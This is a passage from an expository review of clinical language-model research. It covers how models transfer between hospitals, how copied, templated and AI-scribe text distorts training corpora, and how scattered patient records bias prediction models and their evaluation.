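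The type of document and the type of query together explained 49.0% of the variation in scores, slightly more than the 47.6% related to the choice of model. The 49.0% is weaker evidence of a transfer problem than it first appears, because 19.2 points of it came from the query format alone and another 24.6 from some collections being harder on average for all the models. Only 4.0% of the variation came from models doing relatively better on one collection than on another, the effect that could lead a hospital to pick the wrong model.

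Even so, that effect was enough to change which model scored higher. With keyword queries on dictated notes, a general model called Nomic scored 0.768 and MedCPT, a biomedical model, scored 0.624. (A model would score 1 if it always ranked the right document first, and 0.5 if it always ranked it second.) On published case reports, MedCPT led by 0.569 to 0.460. Mikkelsen cautions that the three collections are different genres and don't represent different hospitals.

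### What happens when a model moves

Three studies tested models both on records from the institution where they were trained and on records from elsewhere. *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to identify heart operations from surgeons' reports at the Cleveland Clinic's main campus, then tested it at two other hospitals in the same health system. *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts* (Xie, Terman and colleagues, 2023) trained models on 700 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) and tested them on 100 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Michigan. *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* (Deng, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter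 model to find conditions such as diabetes and hypertension in the German notes of a sleep clinic in Bern, then ran it on 250 English discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV.

| Study | Task | Measure | Home | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Identify common heart procedures | F1 | 0.886 | 0.887 and 0.924 |
| Xie and colleagues | Find the text on seizure frequency | Agreement | 0.90 | 0.89 |
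| Xie and colleagues | Find the date of the last seizure | Agreement | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Xie and colleagues | Decide whether the patient is free of seizures | Agreement | – | 0.12 lower than at home |
| Deng and colleagues | Identify six common conditions | Macro-F1 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Agreement is the share of notes on which the model's answer matched the human reviewer's. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over conditions, with equal weight for each.

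The Cleveland model performed no worse at the two smaller hospitals than at the main campus, despite some differences between them. Coronary bypass operations made up 35% of cases at the main campus and 46% to 47% at the other two, and some surgeons worked only at the smaller hospitals. But surgeons' reports serve much the same purpose everywhere, and all three hospitals belong to one organisation. The transfer test covered only common procedures, so its good result doesn't extend to rare ones. In a separate test, the model averaged an F1 of 0.84 on procedures that occurred in more than 5% of cases and 0.30 on rarer ones.

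### A move down the corridor

Xie and colleagues also tested their models on notes by other doctors at Penn. When the models judged whether a patient was free of seizures, agreement was 0.17 lower on notes by other neurologists than on notes by epilepsy specialists, and a further 0.12 lower on notes by doctors outside neurology. The total drop of 0.29 was more than twice the loss at Michigan. For this task, agreement fell more between specialties in the same health system than between states in the same specialty, which fits the Mayo comparison of record systems.

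The non-specialists' notes weren't much harder for people to interpret. Two human annotators agreed about equally well on notes by epilepsy specialists and other neurologists, and only slightly less well on notes by doctors outside neurology. But the notes differed in content, and annotators could not tell whether the patient was free of seizures in 35% of notes from outside neurology, compared with 8% of the specialists' notes. A cardiologist, for example, may mention epilepsy in one line and spend the rest of the note on the patient's heart.

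To find out what caused the errors, the researchers measured how closely each Penn test note resembled the training notes. They compared the sentence containing the answer separately from the text around it, and measured similarity both by how many edits would turn one passage into the other and by how close the passages were in meaning. Errors in deciding whether a patient was free of seizures were more strongly linked to unfamiliar surrounding text, while errors in finding a particular statement were more strongly linked to unfamiliar wording in the statement itself.

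This helps explain the pattern at Michigan. Epilepsy specialists everywhere are likely to write phrases like "3 seizures in the last 6 months", so a model can find the statement even in an unfamiliar note. But it may have to weigh several statements about the past year to decide whether someone is free of seizures. The researchers could not compare the Michigan notes directly with the training notes because the data had to stay at Michigan.

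The team also had to change the software before it could run at Michigan. The original version used headings to find the patient's recent history, but some Michigan notes had no such headings. The team instead searched for phrases such as "the patient was last seen" and took 1,506 characters from that point. In 85% of notes, this passage contained all the correct information. In the other 15%, it left out information the model needed, so handling Michigan's wording well would not have been enough. A hospital that installed the original software unchanged would probably have had worse results. The Michigan figures may also slightly overstate performance, because one reviewer judged the models' answers directly instead of marking the notes beforehand.

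A model's overall score can rise on a new set of notes even though it gets worse at finding the information they contain. At Penn, the score for finding text on seizure frequency was 0.12 higher on notes from outside neurology than on the specialists' notes. This was because only 7% of the non-specialists' notes stated a frequency, compared with 36% of the specialists' notes, and the models were good at recognising when a note stated none. When a note did state a frequency, the models did worse on the non-specialists' notes.

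A model's overall accuracy can rise when it moves to another hospital, even if it does worse on notes that contain an answer. In an invented example, a model is right on 95% of notes without an answer at both hospitals, but its accuracy on notes with an answer falls from 80% at the first to 60% at the second. If 36% of notes have an answer at the first hospital and 7% at the second, its overall accuracy rises from about 90% to 93%.

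### Does a larger model travel better?

Gao, Zhao and colleagues developed models to detect 22 complications using 146 surgical cases from one Chinese hospital, then tested them on 102 cases from a second hospital (*Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection*, 2025). The second hospital's records were longer, averaging 8,084 tokens per case, including the instructions to the model, compared with 6,842 at the first. The mix of operations also differed. At the second hospital, 14.7% of cases were orthopaedic, while the first had none.

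At the second hospital, a 4-billion-parameter model initially scored a micro-F1 of 0.28. Micro-F1 pools all the complications before calculating the score, so common ones count for more. Asking the model about one complication at a time raised the score by 0.256, and fine-tuning it on the first hospital's cases raised it by another 0.103, to 0.64. An 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.70, and human experts scored 0.69.

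The gain from fine-tuning shows that at least some of what the model learned at the first hospital was useful at the second, but the size of the gain is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.186). Most of the improvement came from better instructions, which a hospital can change without retraining the model. All these scores come from the second hospital, so they measure how well each model worked there, not how much performance it lost by moving.

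Larger models might be expected to lose less performance when they move, because they tend to recognize more synonyms and abbreviations and may depend less on one hospital's phrasing. The Bern and Penn results fit this expectation, but they aren't a fair comparison of size because the tasks and measures were different. The Bern model, with 24 billion parameters, lost only 0.04 while changing country and language, whereas the much smaller Penn models lost 0.12 on one of their tasks between two American universities. In Mikkelsen's retrieval tests, several general models with about 110 million parameters far outperformed one with 7 billion, which suggests that a model's training for the task can matter more than its size.

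### Wording, patients or labels?

A drop in accuracy at a new hospital can come from three kinds of change. Let *z* be the patient's true condition, *x* the note and *y* the label that researchers treat as the right answer. The chance of finding any particular combination in a hospital's data is

P(*z*) × P(*x* | *z*) × P(*y* | *x*, *z*)

P(*z*) describes which patients the hospital sees. P(*x* | *z*) describes how its staff write about a patient with a given condition. P(*y* | *x*, *z*) describes how someone assigns the label, which may depend on both the patient and the note. If Northside and Southside treat the same patients and specialists confirm every diagnosis, the hospitals differ only in P(*x* | *z*). In most transfer tests, at least two terms change.

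The patients, the language and the labelling method all differed between Bern and Boston. The Bern records came from a sleep clinic and were in German, while the Boston records, from MIMIC-IV, came from a general hospital and were in English. In Bern, two doctors with experience in sleep medicine labelled each record, and a third settled disagreements. For the Boston records, the researchers took the labels from billing codes.

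A change of patients alone can lower F1, because the score falls as a condition gets rarer, as it did for rare diagnosis codes. But a lower rate of disease is unlikely to be the main reason for the Bern model's loss. A classifier that finds 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 2% of other patients would have an F1 of 0.88 at Mayo's rate of silent infarcts and 0.84 at Tufts's, a drop the same size as the Bern model's. That classifier would still find 90% of cases at Tufts's rate, whereas the Bern model's F1 fell mainly because it found fewer of them.

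Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in how American hospital notes are written. Staff in Bern often list a patient's risk factors in one section, especially after a stroke, and they suggest the model may have learned to rely on this. That is plausible, but the drop could also come from the labels. Billing coders read the whole record, so a patient can be coded for hypertension even if the discharge summary never mentions it. The model would then appear to have missed a condition that wasn't in its text. Having doctors label the 250 American summaries by the Bern rules would show how much of the drop was real.

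Labels can also change within a single hospital. The heart surgery registry that Lee and colleagues used has revised its definitions several times. When they tested a model on each version after training it on the others, F1 was between 0.87 and 0.89 for the four later versions but 0.83 for the earliest. They attribute the lower score to new practices, such as replacing heart valves through a catheter, and to a change in how the registry classified operations on the base of the aorta.

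Differences in wording are easiest to isolate when the notes describe the same patients. *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles* (2026) compared notes that psychiatrists, internists and language models wrote about identical psychiatric cases. When grouped by how many edits would turn one note into another, the psychiatrists' and internists' notes formed separate clusters, and so did the models' notes. Because the cases were identical, these differences had to come from the writers. Measures based on shared short phrases did not clearly separate human notes from the models', so the apparent size of a style difference depends on the measure used.

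Developers could use the same idea to test a model before moving it. Clinicians would rewrite some of the home hospital's notes in the new hospital's format, keeping every fact, as in Dana's two notes. If the model's answers changed, the wording would be the cause. To estimate the effect of different patients, developers could reweight the home test set so that each condition was as common as at the new hospital. Reweighting would not account for differences within a condition, such as more severe cases at the new hospital.

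The comparison of Mayo and Tufts is a good example of how to study differences in labels. Doctors from both institutions marked the reports by the same rules. The team also took 81 scans from each hospital, removed anything that identified the source, and had two neuroradiologists grade each scan independently. Researchers can use these grades to check whether a report mentions no infarct because the scan shows none or because the radiologist left it out. However, the two hospitals selected their patients differently, by software at Mayo and by hand at Tufts, so part of the gap between 12.5% and 7.4% could come from the selection.

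Developers often know only that a model's accuracy has dropped, and must compare two large sets of notes to work out what changed. In *Interpreting Dataset Shift in Clinical Notes*, Vaez-Ghaemi, Jia and Agrawal (2026) built a test for methods of doing this by creating artificial differences between sets of real notes, so that they knew the right answer in advance. Their own method, which picks out representative notes from each set, identified obvious differences well but did poorly on subtle ones.

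## What do copied, templated and machine-written notes do to a corpus?

Clinicians type only a small part of many hospital notes. They may paste in an earlier note and edit it (copy-forward), or insert a prewritten template, such as a physical examination in which every finding is normal, and change what doesn't fit. The software can also automatically import data from the record, such as the latest blood results. If Dana Marsh spent a week in hospital, her Thursday note might contain Wednesday's history, a standard examination, a table of copper results and one new sentence, "Tremor slightly better."

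*Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 23,630 progress notes, the daily updates on hospital patients. In those notes, 18% of the text was typed, 46% was copied and 36% came from templates.

Copying saves time, and templates help clinicians meet billing and legal requirements. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, also attribute copying to the design of record systems, which require a new note for every encounter and a separate note from every author. Pasting is therefore the main way to keep an old but still relevant fact where colleagues will see it. They warn that simply banning pasting would leave the same facts scattered over many more notes.

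### Half of the words are repeats

Steinkamp and colleagues analysed the University of Pennsylvania health system's notes on adult patients from 2015 to 2020. The 104 million notes covered about 2 million patients and contained 33 billion words. A program checked each note ten words at a time and marked the words as duplicates if the same sequence had already appeared in the patient's record. It marked 50.1% of all words. About 54% of the duplicate text repeated the note writer's own earlier text, and the rest repeated other authors' text, although some of that may come from shared templates. The program missed paraphrases, so the true amount of repetition is probably higher.

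The duplicate share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020. Part of this rise may come from the method, because the data began in January 2015 and text copied from a 2014 note would have counted as new.

Most of this repetition happens within one patient's record. Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad (2013), in *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora*, compared pairs of notes, excluding note types that are mostly templates. On average, 29% of the words matched when the notes were about the same patient and 2.9% when they were about different patients, even though all the patients shared a chronic condition.

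### How one mistake becomes five notes

Suppose Dana mentions on admission that her uncle had hepatitis C, and the junior doctor records it as her own past medical history (PMH).

| Day | Author | Text | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Junior doctor | "PMH: hep C." | Misheard |
| Tuesday | Junior doctor | "PMH: hep C. Tremor unchanged." | Copied from Monday |
| Wednesday | Neurologist | "24F with hepatitis C and tremor." | Reworded from Tuesday |
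| Thursday | Night doctor | "PMH: hep C. Slept well." | Copied from Tuesday |
| Friday | Junior doctor | "Hx hep C. WD confirmed." | Reworded from Thursday |

Five notes by three doctors now agree, but all the evidence comes from one misheard remark. Suppose the odds that a patient like Dana has hepatitis C are 1 to 100, and that one note mentioning it multiplies those odds by five. The odds become 5 to 100, a probability of about 5%. A program that treated the five notes as independent would multiply by five for each note, giving odds of 3,125 to 100, or 97%.

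If a language model were trained on these notes, its training data would contain the false statement five times. Even if one note included the laboratory's negative hepatitis test, the error would outnumber the correction. Steinkamp and colleagues warn that such errors can spread until nobody can correct them, because there are too many copies and no way to mark the information as wrong. Removing exact duplicates from the corpus would help only partly, since the neurologist's version uses different words.

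### Why long stays get more weight

Copy-forward gives extra weight to patients with many notes, because pretraining includes every repeat. Suppose a doctor writes 100 new words each day and carries forward everything from the day before. A three-day stay produces notes of 100, 200 and 300 words, or 600 in total. A 30-day stay produces 46,500. The longer stay has ten times as much new text but adds 77.5 times as many words to the corpus.

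Real doctors delete some of the old text, so the effect is smaller. In the Pennsylvania data, duplication levelled off at nearly 60% in the largest records. At 60%, each new word comes with 1.5 repeated ones, so the record has two and a half times the weight it would have without copying. This adds to a large difference in length. The median patient's record had 4,285 words, but the mean was 16,826 because a minority of patients had extremely long records.

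Copied notes can make one case of a rare condition look like several. Cohen and colleagues found that when they kept only each patient's last main clinical note, medical concepts followed the usual pattern, in which many occur just once. When they kept all the main notes, more concepts occurred four to eight times than occurred once. Eight mentions of Wilson disease could therefore come from eight patients or from eight notes about one patient, and a model would learn much less about the disease from one patient's notes.

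Repetition also makes a model look better by lowering its perplexity. In *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text*, Searle, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2 on MIMIC-III notes and measured a perplexity of 3.15 on held-back notes, compared with 29.57 for the original GPT-2 on web text. Copied passages are easy to predict, but stock phrases and a narrow range of topics must also account for some of the difference. If developers split one patient's notes between training and test data, copied passages will also make the test too easy.

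### What happens when developers remove the copies?

In *Clinical Text Deduplication Practices for Efficient Pretraining and Improved Clinical Tasks*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2023) combined 4.2 million intensive care notes from MIMIC-III and the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They looked for sentences repeated within one note, nonclinical sentences repeated between notes (such as confidentiality notices), and clinical sentences repeated between notes. Removing the repeats within notes cut the corpus from 1.90 billion tokens to 1.89 billion, and removing the repeated nonclinical sentences cut it to 1.87 billion. Removing the repeated clinical sentences as well cut it to 1.12 billion, which was almost all of the total reduction.

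They then trained two existing clinical models, ClinicalBERT and GatorTron, on samples from each version. The paper reports a 16% fall in perplexity, but that figure comes from comparing scores on different test notes. ClinicalBERT scored 29.5 when trained on deduplicated notes and tested on original ones, and 35.3 when trained on original notes and tested on deduplicated ones. Deduplicated notes are harder to predict because the easy repeats are gone. On the original test notes, deduplicating the training notes made perplexity slightly worse, raising it from 28.2 to 29.5 for ClinicalBERT and from 27.4 to 29.9 for GatorTron. On deduplicated test notes, it improved ClinicalBERT's perplexity by up to 1.9% and made GatorTron's slightly worse.

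The researchers also tested whether the models could classify patients as current smokers, past smokers, non-smokers or unknown. The table shows GatorTron's results.

| Extra pretraining | Notes used for the smoking task | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0.648 |
| Original notes | Original | 0.665 |
| Notes without any duplicates | Original | 0.654 |
| None | Repeats within notes removed | 0.673 |
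| None | All duplicates removed | 0.437 |

The test set had only 104 notes, so the first four scores are too close to rank. They do suggest that deduplicating the pretraining text did no serious harm. Deduplicating the notes for the task itself did, and ClinicalBERT's score also fell. (The size of that model's changes is unclear, because the paper gives its starting score as 0.529 in one place and 0.592 in another.)

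Landi and colleagues attribute the drop to lost information. The deduplicated task notes were 96% shorter than the originals, so most statements about smoking had probably disappeared. A template line such as "Tobacco: never. Alcohol: denies. Drugs: denies." may appear word for word in hundreds of records, but each copy describes a different person, and a program that deletes it as a duplicate deletes facts about that person.

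Cahoon and colleagues built a more selective tool called TRACE. Many record systems log which templates and earlier notes went into each new note, and TRACE uses these logs to find templated and copied text. It removes template wording but keeps the first occurrence of a passage that recurs in a patient's record. In the records of 1,000 patients, mostly at Stanford, it removed 47.3% of the characters. Two doctors who reviewed samples of the removed template text judged that clinicians had written at most 6.6% of it themselves.

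The team then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to find facts in the original and shortened notes. With the shortened notes, its average F1 was 0.004 higher for liver transplant patients and 0.009 lower for obstetric patients, so it performed about as well as with the originals. The team did not train a language model on the shortened notes, so whether TRACE produces a better training corpus remains untested.

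### When a repeated sentence is real information

Suppose "KF rings present" appears in Dana's notes for January, April and July. If a doctor examined her eyes each time, the three entries show that the rings persisted for six months despite treatment. If the doctor looked only in January and copied the sentence into the later notes, there is no evidence about April or July. The text is identical either way, and deduplication removes the repeats whether they are evidence that the rings persisted or copies that give a false impression of persistence.

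Searle and colleagues make the same point about progress notes, where repetition can mean that a finding has continued or that someone has confirmed it. Cahoon and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE may remove repeated findings that matter, particularly from physical examination templates with editable checkboxes. Logs of copied text could help researchers tell a new observation from a pasted one, but those who receive only the notes don't have them. MIMIC-III has no such logs, and TRACE removed just 12% of the dataset's text.

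Shortening notes can also remove statements that something is absent. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) describes a model that cut the history section of machine-written notes by 17%. The shorter sections were less repetitive but had lost some pertinent negatives, which are mentions of absent symptoms that help rule out a diagnosis, such as "no jaundice" in a patient with a suspected liver disorder.

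Developers can instead keep the repeated text but label it. Weng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine*, did this for a program that learned to choose ventilator settings from 10,125 intensive care stays in MIMIC-III. They split each note into sentences repeated from the patient's recent notes and new sentences, then gave the program the two sets as separate inputs. The program's choices scored better with separated notes than with unseparated ones on all four methods used to estimate their quality. Unseparated notes brought no consistent improvement over no notes. These estimates come from old records, so they don't show that patients would do better, but they suggest that distinguishing old text from new is itself useful to a model.

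### A corpus written mostly by software

Model-generated text can be much more repetitive. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, analysed the output of a system that turned 167,034 published case reports into training material, including questions with answers, summaries and lists of medications. Of the 2.51 billion tokens in the output, 10.9% were unique, 79.4% were repeats, and the rest were labels and identifiers.

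Most of the repetition arose because the system stored the patient's story, or a sentence from it, with every item it extracted. Each patient's output contained 42.8 of these copies on average, but many were single sentences, so the volume of source text grew only about sixteenfold. Longer, more complex cases produced more items and so more copies. The summaries, which had one entry per patient and no attached story, contained almost no repetition.

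Lazem and Teahan propose that developers report two ratios. The Trainable-Unique Ratio (TUR) is the share of tokens in unique source text or unique generated text. The Context-Copy Ratio (CCR) is the share in copies of the source:

TUR = (unique source tokens + unique generated tokens) / all tokens

CCR = copied source tokens / all tokens

Suppose a 500-token report about Dana yields ten questions, each with 30 tokens of new text and a full copy of the report. The total is 500 + 10 × 530 = 5,800 tokens. Of these, 800 are unique, which gives a TUR of 0.14, and 5,000 are copied, which gives a CCR of 0.86. Storing the report once would remove all the copies without losing any information. In the real corpus, the TUR was 0.109 and the CCR was 0.675. A further 11.9% of tokens were phrases that the model had generated more than once. Deleting these repeats is riskier, because the same advice may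 correctly apply to two patients.

To measure the effect on training, the researchers trained BioClinical ModernBERT further on equal amounts of raw and deduplicated text, then tested how well it found disease names in research abstracts.

| Test set | Diseases | F1, raw text | F1, deduplicated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | All | 0.672 | 0.701 |
| NCBI-Disease | Rare in the corpus | 0.820 | 0.832 |
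| BC5CDR-Disease | All | 0.603 | 0.617 |
| BC5CDR-Disease | Rare in the corpus | 0.599 | 0.587 |

Deduplication improved the overall score on both test sets, probably because the model saw more distinct material, since at most about an eighth of the raw corpus fitted into the same training budget. Lazem and Teahan had expected rare diseases to benefit most, but scores for those diseases changed only slightly, rising on one test and falling on the other. Removing copies restores some balance among the cases in a corpus but can't add new ones. The result may not apply to hospital notes, because both the source text and the tests came from published literature.

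### Notes that an AI scribe drafts

An AI scribe drafts a note from the audio of a consultation, and the clinician checks and signs it. Both versions of MIMIC predate these tools, but a hospital that trains a model on its recent records will include their output in the training data. These drafts enter the record as ordinary documentation, unlike the synthetic notes that researchers create to fill gaps in a corpus.

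AI scribes often make notes longer. In *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, Castro, McCoy and colleagues (2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups in Massachusetts. Notes averaged 7,932 characters without a scribe, 13,629 with an AI scribe and 16,252 with a human scribe. But in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, AI-scribe notes were about 690 characters shorter than other notes after adjustment for differences between visits.

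A longer note can contain less of some kinds of information. The general practitioners in *Ambient scribe in general practice* got notes that were longer in most sections but recorded fewer symptom details. The scribe often missed examination findings because the doctor hadn't said them aloud. A scribe could miss Kayser–Fleischer rings this way if Dana's neurologist examined her eyes without speaking.

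AI scribes may also change how the text of a note relates to its diagnosis codes. Castro and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the psychiatric symptoms described in each note, and AI-scribe notes had the highest ratings. But 9% of those visits had a depression code, compared with 12% of visits without a scribe in the same period. Patients in the two groups had similar scores on a depression questionnaire, but the scribes were not assigned at random, so other differences between clinics could explain the gap. If the scribes did cause it, a model trained to predict codes from these notes would learn a weaker link between symptoms and depression.

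In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and had AI models check the 565 resulting notes against the transcripts. They found at least one confirmed error in 31.3% of the notes. Common errors involved allergies, medications and invented patient identities. Two products recorded what patients said on the telephone as findings from a physical examination, which nobody could have performed. Nothing in such a note would show a model trained on it that the examination never happened.

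The 31.3% figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the same checking model lenient instead of strict instructions, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Most errors in the strict count seem to be real, since two clinicians who reviewed separate samples upheld 32 of 33. But the rate in signed notes could be lower, because no clinician had corrected these drafts and the scribes had no access to patient records, which would have prevented some of the invented details.

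### When models read and learn from machine-written notes

Errors can spread further when another model reads these notes. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) inserted AI-written summaries into the records of 300 MIMIC-III admissions and asked seven models to describe each hospital stay. The summaries made the descriptions slightly but consistently worse. Copied human text of the same length had little effect, whether or not a model had reworded it, so the problem came from the summaries' content, not their machine-written wording.

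The researchers also added a tentative diagnosis that was missing from the patient's codes, as a scribe might write "multiple sclerosis not excluded" in Dana's note. The main model repeated the diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it often accompanies the patient's illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. The model almost always kept the diagnosis tentative. A clinician who checked 24 examples thought that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported, but the model had repeated seven of those 14. This resembles copy-forward, except that each model can reword the claim, which makes it harder to find through deduplication.

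Liu and colleagues tested models that read such notes, not models trained on them. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested an extreme form of training on machine-written notes. They fine-tuned a model on real notes and had it write new ones, then trained a fresh copy of the original model only on the new notes, and repeated the process. In one set of clinical notes, the number of distinct medical terms fell from 656 in the real text to 222 after four rounds of machine-written text. In chest X-ray reports, masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sample, while common findings such as pneumonia remained.

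Hospitals are unlikely to see a collapse this severe, because scribes work from conversations with real patients and clinicians still write some of the text. In the experiment, no new patients entered after the first round. Generating more machine-written text did not prevent the decline, but mixing real notes back in and filtering out poor machine-written ones preserved much more variety. A hospital can do this only if its records show which passages a model wrote.

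## What goes wrong when a patient's record is scattered or incomplete?

Copied notes make a corpus mention an event too many times, but events treated at another hospital are missing from it altogether. Suppose Dana Marsh's history is split among three providers. Her family doctor records raised liver enzymes, and two years later the city hospital diagnoses Wilson disease and starts her on penicillamine. A year after that, she stops taking it, and a hospital near her sister's home treats her for liver failure. The city hospital's records include neither the raised enzymes nor the liver failure, so a model trained on them gets another example of a patient who started treatment and did well.

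Hospital databases contain only what staff recorded. To train a model that predicts liver failure, an engineer has to label every patient, usually with a 1 if a matching code exists and a 0 if it doesn't. A patient whose liver failure was diagnosed only at another hospital therefore gets a 0. The engineer could label that patient "unknown", but then almost every patient without the code would be unknown too, because one hospital's records can rarely rule out a diagnosis elsewhere.

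*Use of an Electronic Health Record Algorithm*, a study of people with HIV in American emergency departments, looked for patients who had dropped out of treatment. It acknowledges that it may have counted some who were getting all their HIV care elsewhere.

### How much care happens elsewhere?

Researchers can estimate what a hospital's records leave out by matching them to insurance claims, because the insurer usually gets a bill wherever the patient goes. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients* for adults in a Florida research network who had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. For each patient, they divided the number of outpatient visits in the network's records by the number in the claims, did the same for hospital stays, and averaged the two shares. A patient with three of ten outpatient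 visits and her only hospital stay in the network would average (0.3 + 1)/2 = 65%.

The average score was 20%, and 92% of patients scored below 50%. The researchers left out patients who scored zero, so the true average is probably lower. The average was 31% in a Louisiana network where patients had commercial insurance. Lee and colleagues also cite earlier averages of 27% in Massachusetts and 26% in North Carolina.

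Coverage differed between racial and ethnic groups, and the pattern varied by state. In Florida, 28% of Black patients, 25% of white patients and 17% of Hispanic patients had coverage of at least 30%, the level the researchers considered adequate. (These shares come from the paper's patient counts, although Lee and colleagues describe white patients as the best covered.) In Louisiana, Hispanic patients had the best coverage, and fewer than 20% of Black patients reached the threshold. A correction developed for one network could therefore worsen errors in another.

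Poor coverage makes patients look healthier than they are. Leaving out the claims lowered the Charlson index, which adds up points for serious illnesses, by 2.24 points for patients with coverage scores below 10%, compared with 0.34 points for those with scores of 80% or more.

Even patients who visit a hospital regularly can have incomplete records there. In *Continuity and Completeness of Electronic Health Record Data*, Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied 3,845 people on diabetes drugs who had a visit or prescription at National Taiwan University Hospital at least every 90 days for 30 months. According to national insurance claims, 283 of them had a heart attack or stroke in the last two years of that period, but the hospital's records showed one for only 143. The two sources still agreed on 96% of patients because most had no such event in either, so a developer who checked only overall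 agreement would see little wrong.

Scattered records also hide the order of events. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Observed, Curated, Reused*, kept only a quarter of the encounters in MIMIC-IV and examined pairs of diagnoses. They could still detect both diagnoses in 79.4% of pairs, but the share they could put in order fell from 76.8% to 12.9%. A model trained on such records might learn that liver problems and tremor occur together in Wilson disease without learning which tends to appear first.

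### Two groups with the same risk

Uneven coverage can make a model wrong about one group and nearly right about another. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients both have a 20% risk of a heart attack, but other hospitals treat 10% of the heart attacks in group A and 50% of those in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have a heart attack | 200 | 200 |
| Treated at other hospitals | 20 | 100 |
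| In this hospital's records | 180 | 100 |
| Risk predicted by a model that fits the records perfectly | 18% | 10% |

If the hospital offers preventive care to anyone with a predicted risk above 15%, everyone in group A gets it and nobody in group B does.

Testing the model on held-back patients from the same hospital won't reveal the error. The test records will show heart attacks in about 18% of group A and 10% of group B, just as the model predicted, because they have the same gaps as the training records. A model that predicted the correct 20% for group B would score worse, with an average loss on that group of 0.36, compared with 0.33 for the model that predicts 10%.

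More records from the same hospital wouldn't help either. The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of events that the hospital treats. A recorded rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 10% if the hospital treats every event, 20% if it treats half, or 40% if it treats a quarter. Developers need information from outside the hospital to tell which is correct.

The gaps also make the model look better at ranking patients. AUROC, a common measure of this, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the event above one who didn't. The model in the example has an AUROC of 0.58 on the hospital's records, but only 0.50, the same as guessing, when measured against all the heart attacks.

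In *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling*, Kar, Bessette and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in two Massachusetts hospital networks. They studied 284,011 patients aged 65 or over with cardiovascular conditions or related risk factors, and linked their records to claims from Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. They used an algorithm to estimate how complete each patient's hospital record was, then compared the top 20% with the rest. The table shows event rates in the network used for training and AUROC in the other network.

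| Heart attack or stroke within a year | Most complete records | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in hospital records | 13.4% | 6.1% |
| Rate with claims added | 20.3% | 23.5% |
| AUROC on hospital records | 0.835 | 0.750 |
| AUROC with claims added | 0.802 | 0.659 |

Based on the hospital records alone, patients with less complete records seemed to have less than half the risk of other patients, but the claims show that their risk was slightly higher.

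Missing outcomes probably inflated the scores for heart attacks and strokes, and the results for deaths support this explanation. Hospitals receive information about deaths from the Social Security Administration, so even the less complete records included 79% of deaths, compared with 26% of heart attacks and strokes. Adding the claims changed the AUROC for predicting deaths by only 0.001.

### Gaps that carry information

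Other gaps arise because a doctor saw no reason to order a test. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) describes 707 patients at a North Carolina hospital. All of them had a blood pressure reading, but more than 99% had no result for homocysteine, a substance in the blood that doctors don't routinely measure. The few who had a result probably had a doctor who suspected a problem.

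Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to measure how well a doctor's decision to order a laboratory test predicts whether the patient will be alive three years later. For 233 of 272 tests, simply having had the test was associated with the chance of survival, after adjusting for age, sex and race. Patients who had been tested were usually less likely to survive, but for 22 tests, including cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine check-ups, they were more likely to.

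For example, among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived. Among patients tested at 4 p.m., 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count and 91.4% of those with a high count survived. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient.

The researchers then compared simple models based on test results with simple models based on timing, which used the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind. Timing predicted survival better for 118 of the 174 tests where either kind of information helped. Much of this advantage came from the interval between repeated tests. When the models used only one test per patient, the hour was the best single predictor for 104 tests and the result was the best for 106. Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, so timing might add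 less to a model that also included the patient's diagnoses and medication.

These signals can be useful to a hospital. *Preserving Informative Presence* tested an early-warning model that used a patient's age and five vital signs. Adding whether staff had ordered laboratory tests, but not the results, raised the model's AUROC from 0.831 to 0.849. Of the 36 papers in the review *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, 24 used a similar approach, adding indicators for missing data or summaries of how often staff took measurements.

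### When the reasons for testing change

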